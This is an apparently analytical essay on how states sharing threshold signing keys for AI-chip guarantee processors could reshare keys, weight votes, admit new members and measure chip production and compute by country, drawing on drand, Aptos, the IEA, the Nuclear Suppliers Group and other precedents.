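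Desmedt and Jajodia therefore have each old holder erase both its share and the sub-shares it sent out, since three of old holder 1's sub-shares would be enough to recover the 8. Not everyone has to comply, because if *t* of *l* holders could sign, the old shares become useless once *l* − *t* + 1 holders have erased theirs. In the example, two of the three must do so. If old holders 1 and 2 erase theirs, the 14 that old holder 3 keeps is useless by itself.

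No calculation can prove that a state has erased its share, because a state that had kept a copy on another machine could send the same messages. A security module that never releases its contents could report that it had deleted the share, but the other members would have to trust the module and its manufacturer. The backups that Petrie recommends for signing keys make erasure harder to prove, because the state would have to destroy every backup too. Inspectors could watch the state destroy the copies it showed them, but not any it had hidden.

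A thief who steals shares slowly is easier to deal with. In proactive secret sharing, the same members periodically refresh their shares by adding points on a random curve whose value at zero is zero. If the original three holders add points on the line 4*x*, their shares change from 8, 11 and 14 to 12, 19 and 3, and the secret is still 5. A thief who took the 8 before the refresh and the 19 after it would calculate the secret as 2 × 8 − 19 = −3, which is 20 modulo 23, instead of 5. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies this method to a threshold version of ML-DSA, a standard signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. To recover the key, an attacker would have to compromise a full threshold of holders between two refreshes. CHURP, a scheme from 2019, refreshes shares while the set of holders changes.

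Refreshing and resharing don't help once someone has collected enough shares from the same period to reconstruct the private key, because both processes keep that key in use. Only a new key solves the problem. A new key is also safer when members expect an expelled state to contest its expulsion, and after many changes of membership, when former members might hold enough shares from an earlier division to sign without any current member.

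Changing the private key requires every chip to install a new public key, which brings back the delays of updating a list and is impossible for chips with a hardwired key. A thief who already has the old private key can also sign a false replacement. The founders might do best to reshare the existing key when a state joins and to change the key on a fixed schedule, perhaps with each generation of chips, so that any secretly kept share would eventually lose its value.

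### Votes as numbers of shares

Shamir's method treats all shares alike, so a state with more votes receives more shares, just as it could hold several keys on a list. At one share for every five votes, the founders again hold 8, 5, 4 and 3 shares, and the thresholds are 14 and 17 out of 20. Each division of a key has only one threshold, so changes to the access structure require a separate key.

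The 85 per cent rule does not automatically protect the policy key. A, B and D together have 16 shares, too few to change the access structure but enough to reshare the policy key. They could divide it among themselves and leave C out, and the chips would not detect the change. The founders would have to enforce the higher threshold elsewhere, for instance in the security modules that hold the shares.

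The old policy shares become useless once members holding 7 of the 20 have erased theirs, which means either A alone or any two of the others. These are the same sets of members that could block a policy update by refusing to sign. A newcomer that trusted A to have erased its shares would need no assurance from anyone else. If A accidentally lost its 8 shares and their backups, the members holding the remaining 12 could neither sign nor reshare, and the policy key would be permanently lost. If D lost its 3, the others could reshare the key and give D new shares.

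If E joins with 25 votes, or 5 shares, the total rises to 25 shares. Of these, 70 per cent is 17.5 and 85 per cent is 21.25, so the thresholds round up to 18 and 22. Every founder keeps the same number of shares but receives new ones, because the curve has changed. The vetoes are the same as they would be with a list of keys and thresholds raised in proportion.

As with a list of keys, E has to prove that it holds its own private key, which in this case decrypts its sub-shares. *Distributed Randomness using Weighted VRFs* (Das, Pinkas and colleagues, 2024) shows that, without such a proof in its system, a participant that set its public key to the square of someone else's could, in a simple case, decrypt the whole secret alone.

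When votes do not divide evenly into shares, rounding can change which coalitions can pass a decision. If E joined with 12 votes and the members issued one share for every five votes to avoid issuing 112 shares, E would be due 2.4 shares. With 2 shares, the total is 22, the thresholds are 16 and 19, and the same coalitions can pass decisions as under the exact votes. With 3 shares, the total is 23 and the policy threshold rises to 17, so A, B and D fall one share short even though their 80 votes exceed 70 per cent of 112. Five states can form only 32 coalitions, counting the empty one, so the founders could check them all by hand.

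For larger groups, Tonkikh and Freitas (2023), in *Swiper*, calculate how few shares are enough. Suppose any coalition with less than a fraction *α* of the votes must hold less than a larger fraction *β* of the shares. They prove that *n* members never need more than this number of shares, rounded up:

*α*(1 − *α*)*n* ÷ (*β* − *α*)

For five states, with *α* at 65 per cent and *β* at 70 per cent, the limit is 23 shares. The closer the two fractions are, the more shares the members may need. The guarantee also does not ensure that a coalition with 70 per cent of the votes has enough shares to sign. Tonkikh and Freitas have a stricter version, in which any coalition with more than *β* of the votes receives more shares than any coalition with less than *α*. Its limit is (*α* + *β*)(1 − *α*)*n* ÷ (*β* − *α*), or 47 shares for the same five states.

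In practice, the totals can be much lower. Tonkikh and Freitas tested their program on Aptos, a blockchain whose 104 validators (the operators who confirm transactions) held about 847 million units of weight. With *α* at one third and *β* at one half, the limit was 139 shares, but the program needed only 27, so at least 77 validators received none. This may be acceptable on a blockchain, but a small state would be unlikely to join an arrangement that gave it votes but no means of signing.

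A coalition whose share of the votes falls between the two fractions may or may not be able to sign. Tonkikh and Freitas close this gap by having members first announce their votes, which are counted at their exact weights, and release partial signatures only after the count passes the threshold. This works only if enough members follow the rule. If the gap let a coalition with 68 per cent of the votes sign, its members could skip the announcement, and rival states might well do so.

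The founders could avoid rounding, because Das and colleagues report that existing schemes can handle a few hundred shares and the founders need only 112 votes. Their own scheme can handle more, because each member sends one message of the same size however many shares it holds. At a total weight of 4,053, its signatures were 34 times smaller than those produced by giving every share its own BLS signature. States would need rounding mainly if they calculated votes from chip production to several decimal places. Each state could then run Tonkikh and Freitas's program to check its own allocation, since the program always gives the same answer for the same weights.

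### Systems that change their key holders

Aptos changes the holders of its randomness key at the end of every epoch, which lasts a couple of hours according to Das and colleagues. In January 2024 it had 126 validators, and the largest had about 20 times the stake (money committed to the network) of the smallest. Stakes can change between epochs, and key shares change with them. The validators of one epoch generate the key for those of the next, according to Aptos Labs, so each incoming set gets a new key. Aptos can replace the key every epoch because the computers that rely on it are online and following the chain, unlike AI chips that may spend a year in storage.

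Frequent changes also create more chances for failure. Sui, another blockchain, generates a new randomness key at the start of each epoch, which requires more validators than normal operation does. On 29 May 2026, many validators were restarting to install an unrelated fix, and too few took part to generate the key. The network switched off its randomness as designed, but a bug erased the record of the failure when validators restarted again. The epoch could not close, and Sui (2026) reported an outage of nearly six hours. States would have more time to recover. If updates lasted three months, the chips would keep running while members retried a failed resharing.

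The closest working parallel is the League of Entropy, the group of independent organisations that runs drand. Its members reshare a key without changing the public key, as the states would. However, each server has one share, and the threshold must exceed half the shares. As of 2021, the League evaluated and voted on new members every quarter, according to drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021).

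In December 2020, the League tried to expand its main network from 18 servers to 22, with a threshold of 12. Drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) records that a bug stopped the resharing but did not interrupt the service. The old shares, which are dangerous if they persist after a successful resharing, kept the service running. A second attempt succeeded a week later.

A test network had more trouble in February 2024, when it stopped for about 45 minutes (McClurg, 2024, *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*). Twelve servers had taken part in its previous resharing, in May 2023, with a threshold of seven. Two failed to complete that resharing, another operator stopped updating its software, and a new member of staff at a fourth organisation overwrote the key by running the wrong command. That left eight working servers, and connection problems during a software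 update then left fewer than seven. The team abandoned the next resharing after further bugs, partly because it was already past midnight for colleagues in Asia. McClurg wrote that everyone was suffering from "ceremony fatigue" and said the new version would let members join a resharing at any time during a week.

These were ordinary accidents among cooperative organisations, and they took out four of the five servers the network could lose and still work. The founders would have a smaller margin, since losing A's shares alone would make the policy key permanently unusable. Regular test signatures would at least reveal a lost share while the other holders could still replace it.

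Replacing the key has caused more disruption for drand's users than resharing. The League relaunched its main network from scratch in July 2020, and drand (2020) warned of downtime until the relaunch was complete. The League later found that one network's signatures did not follow the relevant standard. Shutting that network down at once would have cut off its users, so the League voted to run a replacement beside it for several months, according to Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet*. An arrangement for AI chips would need a similar overlap, with both keys valid until most chips already in use had the new one. Anyone who held the old key could still use it during the overlap.

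The most serious problem was a flaw in drand's software, found by a League member in February 2025, that let one operator issue resharing commands on behalf of others. McClurg (2025) explains in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* that a rogue operator could have accepted new terms in the other members' names, removed them one after another and lowered the threshold until its own servers could recover the entire private key. The flaw had been in the software since June 2024, despite code reviews and an audit of the cryptography. The team issued a fix the day after the report. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the flaw on any major network, because the attack would have been obvious to many of those involved. States could make such an attack harder by requiring an official to approve each resharing on a device that other members' computers could not reach. The chips would not stop an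 attacker who had recovered the key, because the attacker's signatures would match the public key they already stored.

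## Conditions for joining and the votes a new state receives

Members must agree to admit a state before they add a key to a list or divide a key again. They have to settle who may apply, what to inspect beforehand, whose consent they need, how many votes the new state receives and when it can start using them. Aarne and Petrie touch on only a few of these questions. Better evidence comes from organisations that already ration something states want, such as nuclear exports or development loans, although none of them controls a device that locks when its members disagree.

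### Who may apply

Members can publish conditions that any state may try to meet, or they can choose among applicants case by case. If the conditions are published, a government can work out in advance what membership would require of it. If members choose case by case, they can reject a state that passes every technical test but that they do not trust.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing states founded in 1974 to coordinate emergency supplies, has published its conditions for joining. According to S&P Global (2024), a member must belong to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, hold oil stocks worth 90 days of net imports, and contribute to collective action in a major disruption. The last two conditions concern oil, but the OECD condition leaves part of the admission decision to another organisation, and it has kept India out.

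India became an association country of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a tier below membership, in 2017. The IEA (2024) announced that its ministers had agreed to discuss India's request for full membership. But India does not intend to join the OECD, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *India IEA Membership*, an Indian exam-preparation guide. Nobuo Tanaka, a former head of the agency, told S&P Global that the members could amend the treaty or agree unanimously on a "quasi-full membership". In July 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *尼日利亚成为国际能源署准成员国* that the agency had 32 members and that Colombia had been invited to become the 33rd. India was still an association country.

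Brazil is further along in joining the IEA, although it is not an OECD member either. The IEA (2026) announced that ministers at its 2026 meeting in Paris had unanimously affirmed the decision to start Brazil's accession. Brazil has been negotiating its OECD membership since 2022, so it may be an OECD member by the time its IEA accession is complete.

The founders of a chip arrangement would also be tempted to borrow a ready-made list of friendly states. A condition tied to chips, such as a minimum share of the world's AI computing power, would stay suitable for longer because a state that grew into a major producer would qualify automatically. It would also oblige the founders to consider a powerful rival for membership. They could offer states that fall short an associate tier like the IEA's, which had 14 countries by July 2026. The IEA's governing board unanimously approved Nigeria, the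 latest, after extensive assessments, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria, IEA sign deal to strengthen energy data for policy, investment* (2026). Nigeria gets technical help and access to the agency's expertise. An associate of the chip arrangement might see inspection reports without holding a key.

### Inspection before entry

Brazil now has to satisfy the IEA's requirements on oil stocks, emergency measures and data reporting. The equivalent for chips would be an inventory. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to keep a registry of chip plants, AI chips and large data centres, partly so that nobody can use unregistered buildings to stockpile chips that lack guarantee processors. They expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and report them to that body.

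An applicant would have to declare its unrestricted chips before it voted. Otherwise E could join with a hidden stock, vote for strict limits on training runs, and then ignore those limits at home. But E would be reluctant to show its data centres to rivals that might then refuse to admit it. The IEA reduces this risk by taking the political decision to begin before it makes detailed checks, as it did after Brazil's formal request in September 2025. The founders could likewise vote on E in principle, send inspectors, and sign the new list only if the inspectors were satisfied. E would still be exposed if a founder changed its mind between the vote and the signing.

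### The admission vote

Any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can keep an applicant out, because the group decides by consensus. Its members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, and they set it up in response to India's nuclear test of 1974. India applied to join in 2016. China led the opposition, insisting that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never signed. India was still seeking membership in June 2026, when India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms* reported that Slovakia supported its bid and that the group had 48 members.

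India could wait to join because the group had exempted it in 2008 from the main restriction on nuclear sales. It could buy reactors and fuel but had no say in the rules. A state that could buy all the AI chips it wanted would have a similarly weak reason to press for a vote. The order of admission also matters when decisions require consensus. Pakistan applied in 2016 as well, and if India joined first, it could block Pakistan indefinitely.

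In the running example, A, B and C can each refuse E, but D cannot.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a joint project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Its membership terms are unusually complete, though Forethought describes the proposal as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The proposal does not include shared keys for the world's chips. Its closest equivalent is a rule that each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it.

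Forethought's project would have nine founders. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could buy equity if they accepted the rules, which would forbid large training runs outside the project without its approval. Excluding an applicant willing to invest and comply would count as a major decision, for which the draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes. Such an applicant would be harder to block than in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admits a state only if nobody objects.

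Votes would be allocated according to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. All countries in good standing, meaning those that had not trained forbidden models or attacked members, would share another 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be offered for sale in stages. The United States could take ordinary decisions alone and block any major one. It would need almost 15 more percentage points to pass a major decision, and the other founders' combined 15 would be just enough.

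That balance depends on who buys the remaining equity. Companies could invest but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could exclude an applicant by itself. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement.

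### How many votes a newcomer can have

Percentage thresholds preserved the founders' vetoes when E joined with 25 votes, but a larger newcomer would still remove some of them. If *q* is the threshold as a fraction of all votes, a member with *w* votes has a blocking share until the total reaches

*w* ÷ (1 − *q*)

A can veto policy updates as long as the total number of votes is no more than 40 ÷ 0.3, or 133.3. The limit for C's veto over access-structure changes is the same, at 20 ÷ 0.15. The founders hold 100 votes, so A and C keep these vetoes if E receives 33 votes and lose them if it receives 34. B keeps its veto over access-structure changes until newcomers have 67 votes, and A keeps its veto over those changes until they have 167.

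| E's votes | Votes needed for a policy update | Votes needed for an access-structure change | Can block a policy update alone | Can block an access-structure change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 75 | 91 | A | A, B, C |
| 18 | 83 | 101 | A | A, B, C, E |
| 33 | 94 | 114 | A | A, B, C, E |
| 34 | 94 | 114 | nobody | A, B, E |
| 40 | 98 | 119 | nobody | A, B, E |
| 43 | 101 | 122 | E | A, B, E |

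A and C might therefore accept E with 25 votes but refuse it with 40, even if 40 were a fair measure of its chip production. A bargain is most likely between 18 and 33 votes, because E gains a veto over access-structure changes in that range and no founder loses its own. The drawback is that four states would have to agree to every later change in the membership, instead of three.

The founders of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that opened in 2016 on China's initiative, planned for new members to dilute their stakes. They left just under 2 per cent of the bank's million shares unallocated for states that joined later. Any member of the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank may apply. A majority of the bank's governors can admit an applicant, provided they also hold a majority of the votes. Raising the total capital requires two thirds of the governors, holding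 three quarters of the votes. China has about 26 per cent of the votes, so it alone can block a capital increase, but not an admission.

The bank had 57 founding members and about 110 approved members by 2025. Most of the later members were small shareholders. The United States and Japan had not joined, and a stake in proportion to either economy would far exceed the original reserve.

The chip founders could set aside 33 votes in the same way. Newcomers could take up the whole reserve without any founder losing its veto, and A and C might agree to an easier admission vote for states that drew on it. They would give up some choice over who joined in return for a limit on how much influence they could lose. The thresholds would have to be percentages of the votes issued. If unissued votes counted towards the total, an access-structure change would need 114 votes from the start, and the founders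 have only 100.

### When votes make no difference

A newcomer should also check that its votes can change a result. Luxembourg's vote could not when the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, began work in 1958. The Community's Council of Ministers had 17 votes. France, West Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes. Luxembourg could have changed the result only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

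When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, the members adopted a new scale of votes, with a quota of 41 out of 58. Luxembourg had 2 votes, so its share fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent. Its votes could complete the quota if the only other states in favour were the four largest, with ten votes each, or three of those four plus Belgium and the Netherlands, with five each. These cases account for only 5 of the 256 possible combinations of the other eight members, but they gave Luxembourg more influence than it had with the larger share.

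If E accepted seven votes or fewer, it would be in Luxembourg's original position on policy updates, with votes that could never change the result. With seven, the threshold is 75. Any group of founders has either at least 75 votes and does not need E, or at most 65 and cannot reach 75 even with E's votes. An eighth vote raises the threshold to 76, which leaves A, C and D together one vote short and gives them a reason to ask for E's signature.

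For access-structure changes, however, A, B and C hold exactly the required 85 per cent of the founders' votes. Giving E even one vote leaves them short, so they need either D or E to sign as well. D's signature can therefore matter for the first time. If E has between 18 and 33 votes, A, B, C and E must all sign and D is irrelevant again. If E has 34 or more, A, B and E need either C or D. D would therefore prefer E to join with 40 votes rather than 25, the opposite of C's preference, but D cannot insist on it.

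### How the newcomer will vote on the next applicant

Members also have to consider who will join after E, because E will help to decide. Kevin Roberts, an Oxford economist, modelled this problem in *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999). In his model, club members know that the people they admit will vote on later admissions. A member who would benefit from admitting one more person may still vote against it, because the enlarged club would then admit others whom that member does not want.

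Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin extended the reasoning to constitutions in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their model, people who care enough about the future judge a reform by where it will eventually lead. A ruling elite might prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one and still reject it, because the new voters would then introduce full democracy. An arrangement can therefore last even if the people with the power to change it prefer another.

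C could be in the elite's position if it wants E's chip plants inside the arrangement but E would support the entry of its ally F, which C regards as hostile. If E has 25 votes, C can admit E and later refuse F. If E has 40, then A, B, D and E together have 120 votes, one more than they need, and can admit F over C's objection. C should then treat the vote on E as a vote on F as well. It might refuse E even though, if F stayed out, it would rather have E with 40 votes than not at all.

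The limit of 33 votes applies to all newcomers combined. Once E has taken 25, F can have at most 8 without A and C losing their vetoes. If F also asked for 25, A and C might refuse, even though they had just given E the same terms. States that expect to qualify eventually therefore have a reason to apply early, and founders who expect several applicants have a reason to give the first one fewer votes. Both models assume that members can foresee how the others will vote. Governments usually can't, and the uncertainty could make them even more cautious.

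### One seat for several states

Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states share an approver's seat, because they might otherwise have little reason to cooperate. If every approver must sign, the bloc would have as strong a veto as a superpower. In a weighted vote, the effect of sharing a seat depends on how the bloc decides how to vote.

For example, three small states might have 9, 8 and 8 votes, or 25 in all. If they vote separately, A and B need all three to pass a policy update, because the threshold is 88 and A and B's 65 votes plus those of any two of the states come to at most 82. If the three share a seat that any two of them can commit, A and B need only two, because the seat always casts all 25 votes. The third state's votes then count in favour of an update it opposes. In return, any two of the three can block an access-structure change by withholding the seat's signature.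 Two states could not do this if they voted separately, because the change needs 107 votes and the other members would still have at least 108.

The chips could store one public key for the seat, with its private key divided among the three states. Any two of those states could then reshare the private key to include a fourth, without a signature from any founder. A government that the founders had rejected might join this way, and a treaty ban on such resharing would be hard to enforce.

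Votes could also be counted twice if both a bloc and its members join. In June 2026 the European Commission announced that it had signed the American-led Pax Silica supply-chain declaration on behalf of the whole European Union (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Sweden and Finland had signed for themselves, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*. This overlap hardly matters for a declaration, but in a chip arrangement the founders would have to decide whether Germany's data centres earned votes for Germany, for the Union or for both.

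### When the votes begin

A treaty can name the day on which E becomes a member, but a chip that stores a list of keys will count E's votes only once it has installed the new list. Rules the founders adopted earlier will still bind E when it joins. If they passed an update the week before, it would bind E until it expired, perhaps three months later. A and B, which have 65 of the 125 votes, could then keep it in force if the arrangement lets a simple majority extend the current rules. E should therefore ask to see pending updates before it joins, or insist that the founders adopt none while its application is open.

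The founders might prefer to phase in E's votes. E could start with 8, the fewest that can affect a policy update, and rise to 25 when inspectors confirm that its unrestricted chips are on the registry. If the increase needed a fresh vote, A, B or C could block it after E had already complied. The founders could avoid this by putting both steps in the file they sign at the start and making the second depend on a certificate from the inspectors. The inspectors would then control whether E received its remaining votes, so E would want a say in who appointed them.

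### What a state gains by joining

Access to chips is the obvious incentive to join, and the United States briefly tried offering it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule on AI chip exports. According to a White House fact sheet, the rule placed no restrictions on sales to 18 close allies. Buyers in most other countries could import up to 50,000 advanced chips per country, not counting small orders and separate allowances for vetted companies. A government could double its country's cap to 100,000 by signing an arrangement to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

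Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), signing brought a government more chips but no vote on the rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A government that had changed its export laws to earn the higher cap could have lost that cap within four months. Enforcement also depended on promises, since certain buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not rent out the chips to train controlled models for companies based elsewhere. Guarantee processors could enforce this condition directly, but they could not make a chip-producing state keep exporting, so E would want its supply of chips written into the treaty along with its votes.

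Pax Silica has grown without setting such definite terms. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven original signatories in December 2025, where Mint counted six, and 25 by August 2026. Taiwan is not among them, although it endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Admission has been discretionary from the beginning. Ang's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025) says Washington picked its most trusted partners first. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes criticism of the group for leaving out Canada and Mexico.

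The benefits of membership are less clear. Gulf News' *Pax Silica* claims members get preferred access to advanced chips. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the founding document as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new chip policies. If so, any preferred access depends on separate American decisions, and Washington could withdraw it as quickly as it withdrew the higher caps.

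India's experience suggests that joining is much easier when membership gives a state no power over the other members. India was absent in December 2025, and the American ambassador invited it the following month. By November 2026 it was among the ten signatories of the declaration on protecting AI supply chains, at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also signed, although neither was among ITIF's original seven. The ten agreed to set up working groups, with five proposed on subjects such as supply-chain security. India had signed in less than a year, after a decade outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where membership would have given it a veto.

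## Measuring chip production and compute to recalculate votes

The founders could agree on a formula that converts each member's share of chip production or computing power into votes on a fixed date each year, so that members don't have to negotiate every change. The result would depend heavily on what the formula counts, because one country may design a chip, another make it and a third run it.

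### What a formula could count

A typical AI chip starts as a design by Nvidia in California. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. TSMC then packages the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from South Korean firms. The finished chip goes to a data centre, probably in the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the parts that TSMC and ASML supply as currently irreplaceable.

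A formula could give votes for any of these steps, but for each one it would have to credit either the state where the work takes place or the state where the firm has its headquarters. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count both. Swiss firms occupy nine positions in the supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese firms occupy one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither connection alone shows that a government controls the activity.

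Members also need a unit for measuring production. Epoch AI counts the advanced logic wafers and packaging wafers used in AI chips, but measures high-bandwidth memory in dollars. To add these up, members would have to decide how many dollars of memory equal one wafer. Counting finished chips would avoid the conversion but hide large differences in how much memory and packaging each chip contains. Equipment is even harder to measure, because chipmakers use an ASML machine for years after buying it. If the formula counted annual sales, the Netherlands would gain votes whenever chipmakers expanded and lose votes when they stopped expanding.

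Computing power has a more convenient unit, the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch AI in using this unit but warns that it ignores memory and software, which also affect performance. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

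### Shares by country

The United States leads in chip design. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and most of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and most of its advanced plants are in Taiwan.

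Epoch AI also estimates that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the same study in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter. An earlier Epoch AI count of large clusters gave China a higher share, 15 per cent in May 2025, with about three quarters in the United States. The Chinese share may be higher still, because Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds.

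Measuring compute by ownership gives different numbers. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but puts China's share at about 11 per cent, because it measures the chips' electricity use in gigawatts. Less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work, so basing votes on electricity use would roughly double China's votes.

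Official trade statistics are a poor measure of chip production and compute because their categories are too broad to isolate AI chips. They also overstate the share of countries that assemble or re-export goods. According to World Trade Atlas, China accounted for 40.5 per cent of exports of data-processing machines in 2024. The Asset reports that a study by the insurer Allianz Trade ranks Hong Kong third in the world in trade in AI-related goods, with 11 per cent.

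The Gulf states' position depends on whether a formula counts planned compute. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the United States authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Even if each chip counted as five H100s, the 70,000 chips would come to about 2 per cent of the world total. Yet a ranking on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, put the Emirates second in 2025, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the whole world had a few months later, so the figure probably includes planned data centres. The same ranking lists only about 188,000 chips for the Emirates, and each would have to match more than 120 H100s to reach that figure.

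The table compares the six places under each measure. A dash marks a missing or negligible figure.

| What the formula counts | United States | Taiwan | China | South Korea | Netherlands | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by chip designer, 2025 | 1st, over 60% from Nvidia alone | – | small | – | – | – |
| Fabrication of leading AI chips, 2025 | – | 1st, almost all | – | – | – | – |
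| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | 2nd | – | – | 1st | – | – |
| Most advanced lithography machines, 2025 | – | – | – | – | 1st, sole maker | – |
| Exports of all types of chip, 2024 | – | 1st, about 24% | 2nd, 17.6% | 3rd, 17.2% | – | – |
| Trade in AI-related goods, 2025 | – | 2nd, 12% | 1st, 18% | 6% | – | – |
| AI compute by location, 2022 to June 2026 | 1st, 72% | – | 2nd, about 10% | – | – | – |
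| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 1st, at least 71% | – | just over 5% | – | – | – |
| AI compute including planned sites, 2025 | 1st, 39.6 million H100-equivalents | – | – | – | – | Emirates 2nd, over 23 million; Saudi Arabia 3rd, over 7 million |

All of the six except the Gulf states rank first on at least one measure, and the Gulf states rank second on one. Each could therefore propose a formula that sounded neutral but favoured itself. A formula combining several measures would spread the votes more widely, but the members would then have to bargain over the weight of each measure.

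Computing power by location is the best measure if votes are meant to represent the states whose data centres must obey the rules. Production matters more if votes are meant to keep states from leaving, because a chip-producing state can start making chips that lack guarantee processors. A formula that counted only where computing power is located would give the Netherlands and South Korea almost no votes, although the arrangement would depend heavily on both.

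### Chips made in Taiwan

Any formula based on chip fabrication would give most of its votes to Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. China would probably refuse to sign a treaty that gave Taiwan a state's seat, let alone a veto.

BACI, the trade database behind the World Trade Atlas figures, has no entry for Taiwan and includes its exports in a group named "Other Asia, nes" ("not elsewhere specified"). The 24 per cent in the table is this group's share. A formula that relied on BACI would give the most votes to this group, which is a statistical category and cannot sign an agreement.

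Leaving Taiwan's production out would enlarge everyone else's share. Suppose Taiwan made 60 per cent of the chips and another state made 13 per cent. Without Taiwan, the other state's share would be 13 out of 40, or 32.5 per cent, enough to veto policy updates at a threshold of 70 per cent. Reserving Taiwan's votes without issuing them would be worse if they still counted towards the total, because the remaining 40 per cent could never reach the threshold. Crediting the production to China would give it votes for factories it does not govern. Crediting it to the companies that designed the chips would make the formula measure design instead of production, and would give most of the votes to the United States.

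The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting customs territories as well as states. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, three weeks after China. A chip arrangement could open membership to any authority that regulates chip plants. But China might object more strongly to a Taiwanese signature on Chinese chips than to a Taiwanese delegation at trade talks. If it did, the founders would have to give chip fabrication little or no weight in the votes.

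Taiwan's share may also fall. It has promised to invest $250 billion in making more chips in the United States in return for tariff exemptions, according to Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026). A TSMC plant in Arizona would earn votes for the United States if the formula counted chips by where they are made, and for Taiwan if it counted them by where the manufacturer is headquartered.

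### Checking what members have

Members would have to verify these numbers, and even the best current estimates are rough. ChinaTalk reports two estimates of China's computing power, one based on chip supply and the other on what Chinese AI models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident only in the order of magnitude of the supply-side estimate.

Smuggling is one reason. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and of their resale in China. Its estimates through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. That range is 2 to 11 per cent of a world stock of 15 million. An error of that size could easily decide who has a veto. In the running example, D has 15 of the founders' 100 votes and needs only one more to block changes to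 the access structure.

Inspectors can find some hidden chips by comparing customs records from both ends of a trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs records are unusually informative about AI chips at present because nearly all advanced ones pass through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's estimates by location rely on this, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. If the United States made and packaged more of its own chips, fewer would cross a border and the method would become less reliable.

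The arrangement could instead count only chips whose guarantee processors answer a random challenge with their own signatures. The registry would count each processor once. Members would have a reason to declare their chips, since hidden ones would earn no votes, but the incentive is weak. With a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, a state that hid 150,000 of them for a secret training run would lose about 1% of all votes.

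#### Differences in chip quality

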